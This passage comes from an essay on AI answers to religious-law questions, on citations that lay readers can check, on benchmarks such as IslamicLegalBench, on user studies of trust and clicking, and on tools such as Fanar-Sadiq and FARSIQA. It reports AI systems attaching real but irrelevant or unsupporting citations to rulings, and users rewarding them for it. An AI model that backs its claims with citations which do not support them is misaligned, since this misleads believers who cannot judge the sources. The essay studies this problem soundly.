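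Suppose a man in Manchester asks this after his mother dies in Lahore, and the system answers yes and cites the report. He opens it and reads that the Prophet did exactly what he wants to do, so the support looks complete to him. Al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal, the founders of two of the schools, agreed with that reading. But Abu Hanifa and Malik, who founded the other two, held that the prayer for the Najashi was a special privilege of the Prophet and that others should not copy it. Shafi'is and Hanbalis reply that anyone who claims a special privilege needs evidence for it.

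None of these scholars disputes that the event took place, but they disagree about whether the Prophet's action sets a precedent, and rereading the report will not settle that. The citation supports the answer for a follower of al-Shafi'i but not for a follower of Abu Hanifa. If the man follows the Hanafi school, as many families from Pakistan do, the system has cited a real text but given him another school's ruling.

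The gap is wider still when nobody has ruled on the question. In 2023 the law professor and rabbi Michael Broyde gave ChatGPT 4.0 a set of rabbinic texts and asked whether a *kohen*, a man of priestly descent, may perform the priestly blessing in synagogue if he is in a same-sex marriage. Broyde explains in *AI and Jewish Law* that none of the texts discusses this question and that hardly anyone had written about it elsewhere. He had concluded in a separate article that Jewish law permits it.

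ChatGPT based its answers on passages about other sins. One answer cited section 128:51 of the *Shulchan Aruch HaRav*, a later code with a similar name to Karo's, for the principle that even serious sins do not generally bar a priest from the blessing. It then considered whether a separate rule about priestly offences might apply, and leaned towards permission. A longer essay from the same model on the same question concluded that many authorities would probably consider the man ineligible.

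Broyde was surprised at how well ChatGPT did, and newer models may do better. But someone who opened section 128:51 to check the first answer would find, at best, the general principle. ChatGPT itself added the argument that applies this principle to a married gay priest. To judge that argument, a reader has to know which sins the tradition treats as comparable, the kind of question people take to a *posek*, a rabbi qualified to decide Jewish law.

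### What IslamicLegalBench measures

*IslamicLegalBench* tests whether AI answers about Islamic law are right. Its 718 questions are drawn from 38 books of seven schools, written over about 1,200 years. Some ask who wrote a book or whether it covers a topic. Others ask for the conditions of a valid contract, the reason behind a rule, or how the rule applies to new facts. An expert in Islamic law took the material from the books, and OpenAI's language model o3 graded the answers against reference answers. Two other experts independently regraded a sample of 140, and their grades agreed fairly well with each other and with o3's.

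The benchmark defines a hallucination as an answer that is wrong or only partly right and contains content that is invented or diverges from the reference answer. Its scoring rules count every incorrect answer as a hallucination, but the published results do not always follow this. On questions about legal maxims, 23.5% of GPT-5's answers are marked incorrect but only 5.9% are marked as hallucinations. More importantly for citations, a correct answer never counts as a hallucination, so an answer could reach the right ruling, cite an irrelevant verse and still get full marks.

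The same team also ran the test on Ansari, the assistant that searches Islamic texts before it answers. Kadous and colleagues publish its results as percentages, beside those of two general models that had no search tools.

| System | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect | Declined to answer | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari | 64.5 | 23.9 | 11.2 | 0.4 | 21.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6 | 18.7 | 12.0 | 3.7 | 19.2 |
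| GPT-5 | 67.7 | 18.6 | 13.7 | 0.1 | 21.3 |

Ansari uses retrieval, but its hallucination rate was no lower than that of the models that answered from memory. This is a reason to doubt that answers with sources are more accurate, but it does not show that retrieval is useless.

Ansari was running on Gemini 3.1 Pro at the time, and there is no score for that model without Ansari's search tools, so it is unclear how much the tools added. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro, without retrieval, got 62.8% right and hallucinated on 27.5%, so retrieval may have helped a little, or the newer model may have been better.

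Ansari also could not look up much of the material on the test. The questions often concern what a particular law book contains, but the only work of law in Ansari's four collections is an encyclopedia. On the medium-difficulty questions, which depend heavily on exact knowledge of those books, Ansari scored 43.6% and GPT-5 scored 54.0%. A test based on the texts Ansari can search might have given a different result.

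The differences in the table are also small. The overall scores are simple averages across thirteen types of task, and one type, comparing the schools, has only five questions. One answer of that type changes the overall score by about a point and a half, more than the gap in correct answers between Ansari and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three systems have since changed or have successors.

Ansari did best on questions that contained a mistake. It challenged the false premise in 96.1% of these 51 questions, compared with 92.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 82.4% for GPT-5. But 45 of the questions gave the wrong school, author or century for a book, a mistake few lay users would make.

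Most of the model errors in *IslamicLegalBench* would be hard for a lay reader to notice. One task is to identify whether an author mentions another jurist's opinion and, if so, whose. GPT-5 did best of the nine models in the original study, but only 47% of its answers on this task were fully correct. The models' answers were often right that jurists disagreed but credited an opinion to the wrong jurist. A reader who cannot tell Abu Hanifa's view from that of his student Abu Yusuf has no reason to doubt such an answer.

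Even specialists can find such errors hard to identify. One question asks for the conditions that Abu Hanifa set for a *salam* contract, as given in an eleventh-century handbook by al-Quduri. In a *salam* contract, the buyer pays now for goods to be delivered later. The reference answer has six conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the place of delivery, which the graders marked as invented. But the *Hidaya*, a twelfth-century Hanafi work that builds on al-Quduri's text, lists a seventh condition, which is the place of delivery for goods that are costly to transport. Claude's answer may therefore have been correct under Hanafi law and lost marks because the reference answer was incomplete. A lay reader who checked only one of the two books would have thought the question was settled.

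### Plain texts and settled answers

These examples may seem unfair to lay readers, since many everyday questions have a plain text and a settled answer. A Muslim who asks whether she may eat pork can read in Qur'an 2:173 that God has forbidden it. A Catholic who asks at what age he must start abstaining from meat on Fridays in Lent can read in canon 1252 of the 1983 Code that the duty applies once he has turned fourteen. Neither needs a commentary or would learn much more from an expert.

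The objection is right for questions like these, and there are probably many of them. Schools of law share much of their basic teaching, and Atif and colleagues label each entry in their dataset by whether the schools agree. If a system answered only questions on which the schools agree, and cited the plainest text for each, many lay readers could check its citations.

Plain wording does not show that a question is settled. Canon 1203 is at least as plain as canon 1252, but it is no longer law. Qur'an 4:43 is as easy to read as 2:173. The reader has to know already that no later text, narrower rule or rival school affects the answer, because she cannot learn this from the passage itself. An expert who takes two seconds to confirm that 2:173 supports a ruling is still relying on that background knowledge.

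A small change to a question can also mean that the plain text no longer answers it. If the Muslim asks about sweets made with pork gelatine, the system may cite the same verse, but scholars disagree about whether processing turns the pork into a different substance. Canon 1252 also requires adults to fast until "the beginning of their sixtieth year". A person's sixtieth year begins on their fifty-ninth birthday, but many readers would take the phrase to mean their sixtieth.

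AI systems have not always answered ordinary questions well either. Atif and colleagues asked six models 120 questions about subjects such as prayer, fasting, purification and marriage, and compared the answers with each school's rulings in a standard encyclopedia. GPT-4o, the most accurate model, answered 46% fully correctly in English and 28% in Arabic. The models date from 2024 or earlier and their successors are much stronger, so the figures are weak evidence of current accuracy. They do show that basic questions about worship can be difficult when the answer has to match the user's school.

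Settled questions are also the ones where a citation helps least, because believers often know the answer already. People are more likely to ask a system about having an anaesthetic during a fast or saying a funeral prayer for someone who died abroad, where they do not know the answer and the text does not plainly give it.

### An illustration with invented numbers

This illustration uses invented numbers only to show how to calculate how much a lay reader's approval of a citation should add to confidence in it.

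Suppose a system produces 1,000 citations to real, correctly quoted passages, and 800 of them support their rulings. A lay reader opens every one. She accepts 760 (95%) of the supporting citations and 170 (85%) of the other 200, because those passages are also real and on the right subject. Of the 930 citations she accepts, about 82% support their rulings, compared with 80% of the original 1,000.

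An expert checks the same 1,000 citations. He also accepts 760 of the supporting ones, but he accepts only 40 (20%) of the unsupported ones, so 95% of the 800 he accepts are sound. It is realistic to assume that experts make some errors. When another assessor regraded 48 of the legal answers for Magesh and colleagues, the new labels matched the original ones only 85.4% of the time.

The lay reader and the expert both accept 95% of citations that support the ruling, but the lay reader accepts more of those that don't. The lay reader accepts 85% of unsupportive citations, so their acceptance is only weak evidence that a citation is sound. The expert is almost five times as likely to accept a supportive citation as an unsupportive one.

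The result also depends on how often the system's citations support the rulings they are cited for. Only this share changes in the table, and both readers stay the same.

| Share that support their rulings | Share sound among those the lay reader accepts | Share sound among those the expert accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 83% |
| 80% | 82% | 95% |
| 95% | 96% | 99% |

In every row, the lay reader's acceptance adds at most three percentage points. Reading the passages may raise her confidence by much more than that. With a very good system her confidence would usually be justified, but almost entirely because of the system's accuracy rather than her checking.

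She would do better on familiar subjects. Suppose she knows enough about food and drink to accept only 40% of the unsupported citations on those topics. If 80% of the system's citations are supported, about 90% of the ones she accepts would be.

Her rejections are somewhat more informative than her acceptances, but still unreliable. In the original example she rejects 70 citations, of which 30 are unsupported and 40 are sound. A citation she rejects is therefore about twice as likely to be unsupported as one picked at random, but most of her rejections are still wrong. The expert rejects 200, of which 160 are unsupported.

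## What users do when an answer carries citations

Readers benefit from checkable citations only if they try to check them. When the dental patient receives an answer with two references, she may trust it more, prefer it to an answer without any, click on a reference, read the passage, or act on the ruling. She can do any one of these without the others, and most researchers have measured only one or two of them. The best evidence comes from studies of secular questions, because hardly anyone has studied how believers use citations.

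### Trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on 13 March 2024 with 303 participants from an online panel. Each participant asked GPT-4 ten questions of their own and got answers of up to three sentences. Depending on the participant's group, each answer had zero, one or five citations. Each citation appeared as a number, and hovering over it showed the web address.

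Some participants got relevant web addresses, which the researchers found by searching Google for the text of the answer. These pages were therefore likely to be on the right subject, but they did not necessarily support the answer. Other participants got random addresses from earlier participants' questions.

Ding and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Trust averaged 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, they found that citations raised trust by 0.39 points. The gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random.

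That second result is puzzling, because random and relevant citations looked the same until someone moved the mouse over them, and participants did that for only about one answer in ten. To produce an average gap of 0.27, trust in those few answers would have had to drop by nearly three points. But trust still averaged 7.55 for answers whose random citations participants had looked at. The gap may partly reflect chance differences between the two groups. The published analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as ten independent observations, which makes chance differences look more significant than they are.

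*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, run in March and April 2024. Its 4,927 participants roughly matched the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each saw the same nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines, with answers from Google's AI search. One group of 785 saw the answers with clickable references, and another of 814 saw them without.

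Participants rated each answer on seven-point scales for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into a trust score. References raised this score slightly, by 0.091 points. They also slightly raised people's willingness to share the answer with a friend, by 0.121 points on another seven-point scale.

Li and Aral also tested whether the quality of the references mattered. They prepared a second version of seven of the nine answers, each with one bad reference. Five had a broken link, and two had a working link to an irrelevant page. Each participant in the reference group saw three of these seven answers with the bad reference. Trust was 0.021 points lower for those answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and willingness to share hardly changed.

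The irrelevant links most closely resemble unsupported citations in religious answers, but their effect was measured least precisely. The estimated effect on trust was close to zero, with a margin of error of about 0.13 points either way. An irrelevant link could therefore have cancelled the whole benefit of having references, and the experiment might not have detected it.

The two remaining answers already had faults when Google produced them, and like the cremation answer, both cited sources that did not support their claims. One was supposed to describe government policies against inflation, but it included policies against deflation and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References significantly raised trust in this answer too. The other said that adults aged 19 to 26 should have a vaccine booster every ten years, while the article it cited recommended the booster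 for a much wider range of ages. References did not significantly raise trust in that answer.

References raised trust more among people without a college degree than among graduates, a difference that Li and Aral show only in a chart. Educated believers may still be misled by religious citations, since an engineer with two degrees may know no more than anyone else about how Hanafi jurists treat a hadith.

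However, people seem a little wary of AI answers, at least about sharing them. Li and Aral presented the same nine answers to another group as ordinary Google results and told participants that AI had not written them. This group was 0.141 points more willing to share the answers than the group that saw them as AI answers without references. Its trust score was also 0.043 points higher, but that difference was not significant under a stricter statistical test. Adding references to the AI answers offset most of the reluctance to share them.

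*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment with 5,151 people, compared several ways of showing how reliable a chatbot's answer was, including sources and confidence ratings. These had a small effect on people's first impressions, but the effect disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct. Participants were sceptical of medical answers regardless of what the chatbot displayed with them.

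The patient may be as wary of an answer about fasting as of one about medicine, but in most cases nobody will tell her later whether the ruling was right. She also can't judge it by the result, as a gardener can when bad advice kills a plant, because a fast that a jurist would call invalid feels the same as a valid one. Any effect the references had on her first impression could therefore last.

### Preference

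People can prefer one answer over another without trusting either. The largest study of preferences comes from Search Arena, a public website where users put a question to two unnamed AI models that search the web, then vote for the answer they like better. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes there for their paper *Search Arena* between March and May 2025, on questions in about 70 languages.

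The researchers analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from paired contests. Their version gives each feature of an answer a coefficient, which shows how much the odds of winning rise when an answer has more of that feature than its rival. Zero means no association. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so answers with more citations tended to win.

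The researchers then had a language model read the cited pages from about 800 conversations and label each citation as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. An increase of one unit on the researchers' scale therefore corresponds to about 33% higher odds of winning the vote if the extra citations support their claims, and about 31% higher odds if they are irrelevant. Contradicting citations had no significant association with the votes.

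Miroyan and colleagues found that many of the irrelevant citations came from models citing loosely related pages, making up connections, or stating inferences that differed slightly from what the source said. Mouhoub describes the same fault in Islamic systems. If voters on secular topics rarely penalise this, readers of religious law are unlikely to do better, since the sources are harder to read.

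These results are correlations, and answer length makes them harder to interpret. Length had an even larger coefficient, at 0.334, and longer answers have room for more citations of every kind. Some voters may have wanted the extra detail and ignored the references. The votes are also noisy. When three experts judged a sample of 100 contests, they agreed with the user's choice 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

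Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse with voters, and answers that cited blogs and social media did slightly better. In a summary of the project, Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users care about the number and type of sources but "are not sensitive to relevance and quality". Readers can see a source's name without opening it, so "Sahih al-Bukhari" may likewise carry weight with a Muslim reader whether or not the cited report has anything to do with injections.

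### Clicking

Ding and colleagues also recorded how often people checked a citation. Participants checked at least one citation in 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had them. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 (42%) checked at least one during the experiment.

In this study, participants "checked" a citation if they moved the mouse over its number and saw a web address, whether or not they opened the page. Among people who saw one citation per answer, 25% checked at least once, compared with 58% of those who saw five. Some of these mouse movements may have been accidental, which could explain part of the difference, since it is easier to hover over one of five numbers by accident than over a single number.

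People who checked citations more trusted the answers less. Ding and colleagues expected this from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. Their data cannot show whether doubt led people to check or an unhelpful web address led them to doubt. The second explanation looks weaker, because people who had looked at a random citation did not rate later answers lower.

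If doubt leads people to check, they will check suspicious answers more often than the average rate suggests. This is less useful for the Shema question, where the system's answer matches the opening line of a genuine text and gives the user no particular reason to doubt it.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked twelve students to use nine AI systems and judge whether the answers were accurate, and recorded their mouse movements and clicks separately. ChatGPT's references drew the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Most satisfaction scores were above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references. Twelve students are too few for a reliable rate, but they opened few sources even though they had been told to judge accuracy, something most chatbot users are not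 asked to do.

Outside the laboratory, the rate can be much lower. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used browsing records from March 2025 shared by 900 American adults. The records covered 68,879 searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary, according to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*. Users clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, and in 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

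The 1% figure probably understates how often people would check an important answer. Many searches are for things like an actor's age, where nobody needs a second source. A person who asks whether she can take medicine during a fast has more reason to check. Searches that produce summaries may also differ from those that don't, so the summaries may not fully explain the drop from 15% to 8%.

People report more checking than these records suggest. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American AI users, most said they verify answers at least some of the time, mainly by looking for information elsewhere or inspecting the sources. This is compatible with the experiments, because someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say she verifies sometimes, and 42% of Ding and colleagues' participants checked at least once in ten questions.

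The survey also points to checks that click data miss. A user who takes a Qur'an from the shelf, or types the verse number into another site, has checked the citation without clicking on it. This may be common among religious users, who often own the cited book. Users could therefore be looking up verses more often than click logs show. For an Arabic encyclopedia of fiqh, which few lay people have at home, the difference is probably small.

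### Reading and acting

None of these studies shows what people read after they clicked. Li and Aral come closest, because they recorded how long participants spent on each page and how often they clicked anywhere on it. References added about six seconds per page and one extra click for every three pages. Participants also had to click to enter their ratings, so it is unclear how many of the clicks were on references.

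An extra six seconds is not enough time to open an article and find the relevant passage, but it is an average, so a few people may have read carefully while most read nothing. The extra time came mostly in the first three of the nine tasks, so participants may have become less careful as they went on. People whose first answer contained a bad reference did not trust that answer significantly less, and Li and Aral found no evidence that the extra effort had helped anyone notice bad references.

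Users can also check by asking the chatbot itself. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examines 489,283 real exchanges to see whether users' next messages accept the answer, ask for its basis or dispute it. It points out that a request for confirmation can send the user back to the same system that made the claim. If the patient asks whether the cupping report really covers injections, she may get a confident answer that repeats the mistake. Chat records also miss anyone who closes the chat and looks the passage up.

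What people do with an answer matters most and is hardest to study. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) comes close to studying it directly. Physicians judged written cases using an AI tool that displayed its sources. The tool made them more accurate overall, but they also relied on it when it was wrong. The researchers conclude that a displayed source, which is supposed to invite scrutiny, "can instead substitute for it".

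Every physician saw citations, so the study cannot show that the citations caused the misplaced reliance. The physicians might have followed the tool without them. They also worked on written cases, not with patients. The result is still a warning about lay readers, because the physicians were misled despite having the training to judge the sources.

### Believers

There does not seem to be a published study of how often believers check the citations in AI answers, although a small or unpublished one may exist. Research on religious users has mostly measured other things. Ansari's usage figures cover what people ask and which texts the model searches. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* evaluates the answers of six AI systems and the sources they cite, but not what readers do with them. Ahmad reviews earlier work in which students liked religious chatbots, educators were more cautious,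 and WhatsApp chatbots were popular for informal learning in Indonesia. Zheng et al. (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, examine how religiosity relates to seeking moral advice from AI, which comes before any checking.

In November 2025, the research company Barna asked 1,514 American adults whether spiritual advice from AI was as trustworthy as advice from a pastor. Beliefnet reports that 34% of practising Christians said it was, compared with 29% of non-practising Christians and 27% of non-Christians. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* reports that 83% of practising Christians also say they worry about AI misinterpreting scripture.

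Some people must hold both views, since the two percentages add up to more than 100. Neither figure predicts what a person does with a particular answer. Someone who worries about misinterpretation may look up every verse, or may be reassured just by seeing a verse number. Responses to the question about pastors are also hard to interpret, because a person can agree out of trust in AI or distrust of pastors. Barna also found that questions about faith rank well below everyday tasks among practising Christians' uses of AI, so many respondents may have been imagining a situation they had never been in.

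There are good reasons to expect devout users to check more than Ding and colleagues' participants did. They have more at stake, since a wrong answer could mean repeating a fast or living with a forbidden loan. Many own the scriptures and know them well. Their traditions also praise checking. Qur'an 49:6 tells believers to verify news that an unreliable person brings them, and Acts 17:11 commends the people of Berea for searching the scriptures to see whether Paul's teaching was true. Some religious AI tools give similar advice. Religion Unplugged's *New Study Shows Christians Trust AI For Their Spiritual Growth* reports that one Christian chatbot tells users to "always verify AI responses with scripture".

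There are also good reasons to expect believers to check less. Lay people usually learn religious law from experts, and many are used to accepting a ruling without examining the evidence for it. A Muslim who asks a mufti a question, or a Jew who asks a posek, normally wants an answer, not a set of sources to assess. To someone who reveres the Qur'an, questioning an answer that quotes it may feel like questioning the Qur'an itself. A believer who recognises a famous verse may also see no need to look it up, although the verse may not support the ruling.

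Devout users are probably more likely to notice an invented or misquoted verse, especially if they have memorised much of the text. Their devotion would help them less in judging a verse's legal force, because a person can know Qur'an 2:187 by heart and still not know how jurists apply it to an anaesthetic. They may also be more likely to ask an imam, which click records would not capture. They may well look up scripture more often than secular users look up web pages, but there is no good reason to think they are much better at spotting unsupported citations of legal works.

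### How many unsupported citations readers would catch

Suppose AI systems give lay readers 1,000 unsupported citations. If readers check 9.8% of them, they open 98. If they reject 15% of those, as in the earlier illustration, they catch about 15 of the 1,000, or 1.5%, and miss the other 985.

The 15% in this calculation is an invented number. The 9.8% is real, but it comes from secular questions and counts hovering over a citation as checking it. The calculation treats each hover as a full reading of the passage, which overstates how much users read. It also applies a per-answer rate to single citations, although a reader who checks an answer with five citations may look at only one.

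Other assumptions could make the result too low. One is that readers are no more likely to check an unsupported citation than a sound one. If doubt made them twice as likely to check the unsupported ones, they would catch about 3%. The calculation also leaves out people who look up the passage in their own books or reject an answer because they already know it is wrong.

The table shows the share of unsupported citations that readers would catch at other rates. The 1% row uses Pew's figure for clicks on links in AI summaries. The columns use the invented rejection rates from the earlier illustration for a lay reader, a lay reader on a familiar subject and an expert.

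| Share of citations checked | Lay reader (rejects 15%) | Lay reader on a familiar subject (rejects 60%) | Expert (rejects 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 9.8% | 1.5% | 5.9% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 30% | 40% |
| 100% | 15% | 60% | 80% |

If lay readers checked every citation, they would catch ten times as many unsupported ones, but they would still miss 85% of them. Expertise alone is not enough either, since an expert who checked as rarely as Ding and colleagues' participants would miss more than 90%.

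Lay readers also reject some sound citations. In the earlier illustration, 200 of every 1,000 citations were unsupported, and the lay reader wrongly rejected 5% of the sound ones she opened. If she opened 9.8% of the 1,000, she would reject about three unsupported citations and four sound ones. A developer who relied on complaints from users like her would receive seven, most of them mistaken, and would not hear about the other 197 unsupported citations.

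## Tools that help a lay reader check

Developers can help lay users catch more bad citations by having the software do some of the checking before the answer appears, or by laying out the answer so that users can check it more easily. Fanar-Sadiq, the Islamic assistant on the Fanar platform, does some of both. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes the assistant in enough detail to compare its features with the six checks, which cover existence, wording, standing, meaning, legal force and the user's own circumstances.

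### Routing and verse lookup

When the dental patient types her question, a language model assigns it to one of nine types. These include requests for a ruling, a Qur'anic verse, prayer times, and a calculation of inheritance or zakat, the alms that Muslims owe each year. If the model's reported confidence is low or its output is garbled, a simpler program compares the question with stored examples. On 705 real questions from the chat interface, the labels from this combination matched those of human annotators 90.1% of the time, about the same as GPT-5 and Gemini.

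Routing determines which of the six checks the software can attempt, though it performs none of them itself. If the classifier mislabels an inheritance question as a general legal one, a language model will write the answer and the calculator will never run, and the user may not know that a calculator exists.

A request for a verse, such as Qur'an 2:187, goes to a lookup program that rejects verse numbers that do not exist and copies the Arabic and an English translation from a database, with a link to the verse on quran.com. The model answering a legal question can call the same program for exact wording. For verses that the model writes itself, *Fanar 2.0* adds software that detects Qur'anic text in a finished answer and replaces it with the canonical verse.

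For the Qur'an, these features come close to settling whether a cited verse exists and is quoted correctly. The remaining risk is a match with the wrong verse. *Muslim* (2026), a paper on an Arabic voice assistant, reports that 16.5% of the Qur'an's verses share their first four words with at least one other verse. Its program for recognising recited verses passed 122 of 124 tests. In both failures, one wrong word made the recitation an exact match for a different verse. Software that repairs quotations could make the same mistake and display an accurate copy of the wrong verse. Even a correct repair changes only the quotation, so any conclusion based on the faulty wording stays in the answer.

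Hadith quotations are checked less reliably than verses, and Abbas and colleagues list better validation of them as future work. The patient can therefore rely more on the wording of the verse than on that of the hadith about cupping.

### Legal answers

When a user asks for a ruling, Fanar-Sadiq searches a collection that includes the Qur'an, hadith, classical books of law and modern fatwas, and by default gives the language model up to twelve documents. Its instructions require the model to state the scope of the ruling, keep the ruling separate from the evidence, and state any uncertainty when sources conflict. They also rank sources of authority, with the Qur'an first, then sound hadith, scholarly consensus and analogy.

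In the system Abbas and colleagues describe, the model attaches a numbered tag to each piece of evidence. Once the answer is complete, the software matches the tags to the retrieved documents and builds a list of references with links. This helps a reader check that a source exists, and the stored details about each document, such as its author and category, help a little in judging its standing. But, as in Ansari, none of the described steps for processing the tags compares the sentence with the document it cites.

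Separating the ruling from the evidence helps a reader check meaning and legal force, because it shows where the source stops and the system's reasoning begins. In the patient's answer, the verse about eating and drinking would appear as evidence, and the claim that an injection is neither would have to appear elsewhere. She could then see that the answer depends on a step that neither source contains. She still couldn't tell whether jurists accept that step, but she would know what to ask an imam.

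For a lay reader, the most useful instruction to the model may be to state the ruling's assumptions. If the answer states that it assumes the injection contains no nutrients and the patient is otherwise well, a reader on a nutrient drip can see that the first assumption is wrong in her case without knowing any law. Part of the sixth check then depends on facts about her own life, which she knows better than a mufti does. This only works if the model lists the facts that matter, and Abbas and colleagues do not report how often it does.

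### Inheritance and zakat

Fanar-Sadiq calculates inheritance with fixed rules. The program assigns the shares laid down in the Qur'an, gives what is left to relatives in a set order, and adjusts the result if the shares add up to more or less than the estate. In certain cases where the schools differ, it shows the competing results side by side.

One of these cases involves a woman who dies leaving a husband, a mother, two half-siblings on her mother's side and a full brother, with no other close relatives. If the estate is £120,000, the husband takes half (£60,000), the mother a sixth (£20,000) and the half-siblings a third (£40,000). In the Hanafi and Hanbali schools, the full brother gets nothing because the other shares use up the estate. Malikis and Shafi'is find it absurd that he does worse than the half-siblings when he has the same mother, so they divide the £40,000 equally among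 all three, which gives him £13,333.

A lay reader who sees both results learns that the answer depends on the school, which she might not have learned from a single genuine citation. This helps her judge the ruling's legal force and how it applies to her own family. She can also confirm that each column adds up to £120,000. She still needs an expert to check whether the program represents the schools correctly.

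Abbas and colleagues tested the calculator on cases taken from fatwas on the website IslamWeb, using GPT-5 to judge whether the results matched. In the main run, 802 of 883 results (90.8%) matched. A second run with a different setup for extracting and judging the cases gave 84.5%, so the match rate depends partly on how a model processes the fatwas.

The zakat calculator handles disagreement differently. A Muslim owes zakat only if their wealth reaches a threshold, which jurists set at the value of a certain weight of gold or of silver. The calculator uses whichever is lower, on the view that this benefits the poor. If gold costs £100 a gram and silver £1, the threshold is £8,500 by the gold standard of 85 grams and £595 by the silver standard of 595 grams. A person with £5,000 in savings would then owe £125 according to the calculator but nothing by the gold standard. The arithmetic is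 right in both cases, so a user who checked it carefully would still not discover that the calculator had chosen between two legal standards.

Side-by-side results are also easier to produce for inheritance law than for other questions, because programmers can write each school's inheritance rules as arithmetic. For the funeral prayer in Manchester, Fanar-Sadiq would need its search to find both opinions and its model to report them fairly.

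### What the evaluation measured

Abbas and colleagues tested Fanar-Sadiq on five sets of questions. Its average score was 76.5%, compared with 77.1% for GPT-5 and 79.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. Its best result relative to the other models was on IslamicFaithQA, a set of short factual questions in Arabic and English, where it scored 65.4% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 56.6%. On 2,000 fatwa-style questions, it scored 65.1% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 67.0%.

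The general models had no search or other tools in these tests, so the results do not show how Fanar-Sadiq compares with a current chatbot that can search the web. Fanar-Sadiq has a calculator for inheritance questions, but it scored 72.2% on the multiple-choice ones, while Gemini scored 94.5%. Abbas and colleagues think it may compute the right shares and then pick the wrong option.

All five tests compare the answer with a reference answer. None scores the citations separately or measures whether users can verify what they read. The evidence from users is about 1.9 million uses and 6,441 ratings, 77.4% of them likes. Search Arena's voters liked irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, so a high share of likes is weak evidence that anyone checked the citations.

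Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could give lay Muslims answers, some with unsupported citations planted in them, and count how many of those citations the participants found with and without the separated evidence and stated assumptions.

### Automatic support checkers

An automatic support checker is a second model that judges whether a cited passage entails the statement it is cited for, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the statement. Developers can use it to check every citation, which no lay reader would do.

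Researchers often summarise the results with two measures that Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. The patient might receive an answer with four statements and three citations:

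| Statement | Citation | Does the passage support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The fast lasts from dawn until nightfall. | Qur'an 2:187 | Yes |
| The Prophet underwent cupping while fasting. | Bukhari 1938 | Yes |
| A dental injection does not break the fast. | Qur'an 2:187 | No |
| You do not need to make up the day. | None | No |

Two of the four statements have full support, so recall is 50%. Two of the three citations support their statements, so precision is 67%.

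The scores weight every statement equally, although the patient asked only about the injection. If the system added six more sentences of background, each with a sound citation, recall would rise to 80% and precision to 89%, but the ruling would be no better supported. A score for religious answers would be more informative if it separately counted the sentence that states the ruling.

Liu and colleagues used human judges to examine four AI search engines. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Systems have improved since then, but unsupported statements were still a problem in 2025. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a model to check medical answers and found that the cited sources did not support about 30% of the statements from GPT-4o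 with web search. GPT-4o is now old too, so this figure is a poor guide to the best current systems.

The closest measurement for Islamic questions comes from *FARSIQA* (Aghajani Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025), which describes a Persian system that searches religious encyclopedias and question-and-answer sites. The model may use only the retrieved evidence and must put a numbered citation after each piece of information. It must present disputed theological views neutrally and may not issue fatwas. If someone asks for a ruling, it must advise them to consult a qualified authority.

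A second model then judged whether the evidence fully supported each answer. It found full support for 81.6% of the system's answers and 80.4% of a basic retrieval system's. But in another of the paper's comparisons, the full system's figure is 62.5%. Aghajani Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli do not explain the difference in their discussion of the results, and the comparisons may have used different questions. So about one in five to two in five of the system's answers contained something the evidence did not fully support, despite the rule against it.

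The same experiments show that an answer can be correct without being fully supported by its citations. When the researchers used a specialised reasoning model for every step, the answers scored highest for correctness, at 4.33 out of 5 compared with 4.06 for the normal system, but only 57.7% of them had full support. A capable model can reach the right answer from its own knowledge and attach a citation that does not establish it, so learning that the answer was right gives a reader no reason to trust the citation.

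Aghajani Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli also examined 122 questions that the system had handled badly. In 54.9% of them, it found the right documents but drew the wrong answer from them, for example by confusing how two people were related. In 27.9%, it failed to find the information. So more than half of the bad answers could have come with a reference to a relevant document.

FARSIQA also checks its evidence before it writes. A model lists what the question requires, compares the list with the retrieved documents, and either searches again or proceeds. Its decisions matched those of the judging model 66.0% of the time. Checking a finished citation is a different task, but this result is a reason not to assume that one model can reliably supervise another.

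### Citations that the law has set aside

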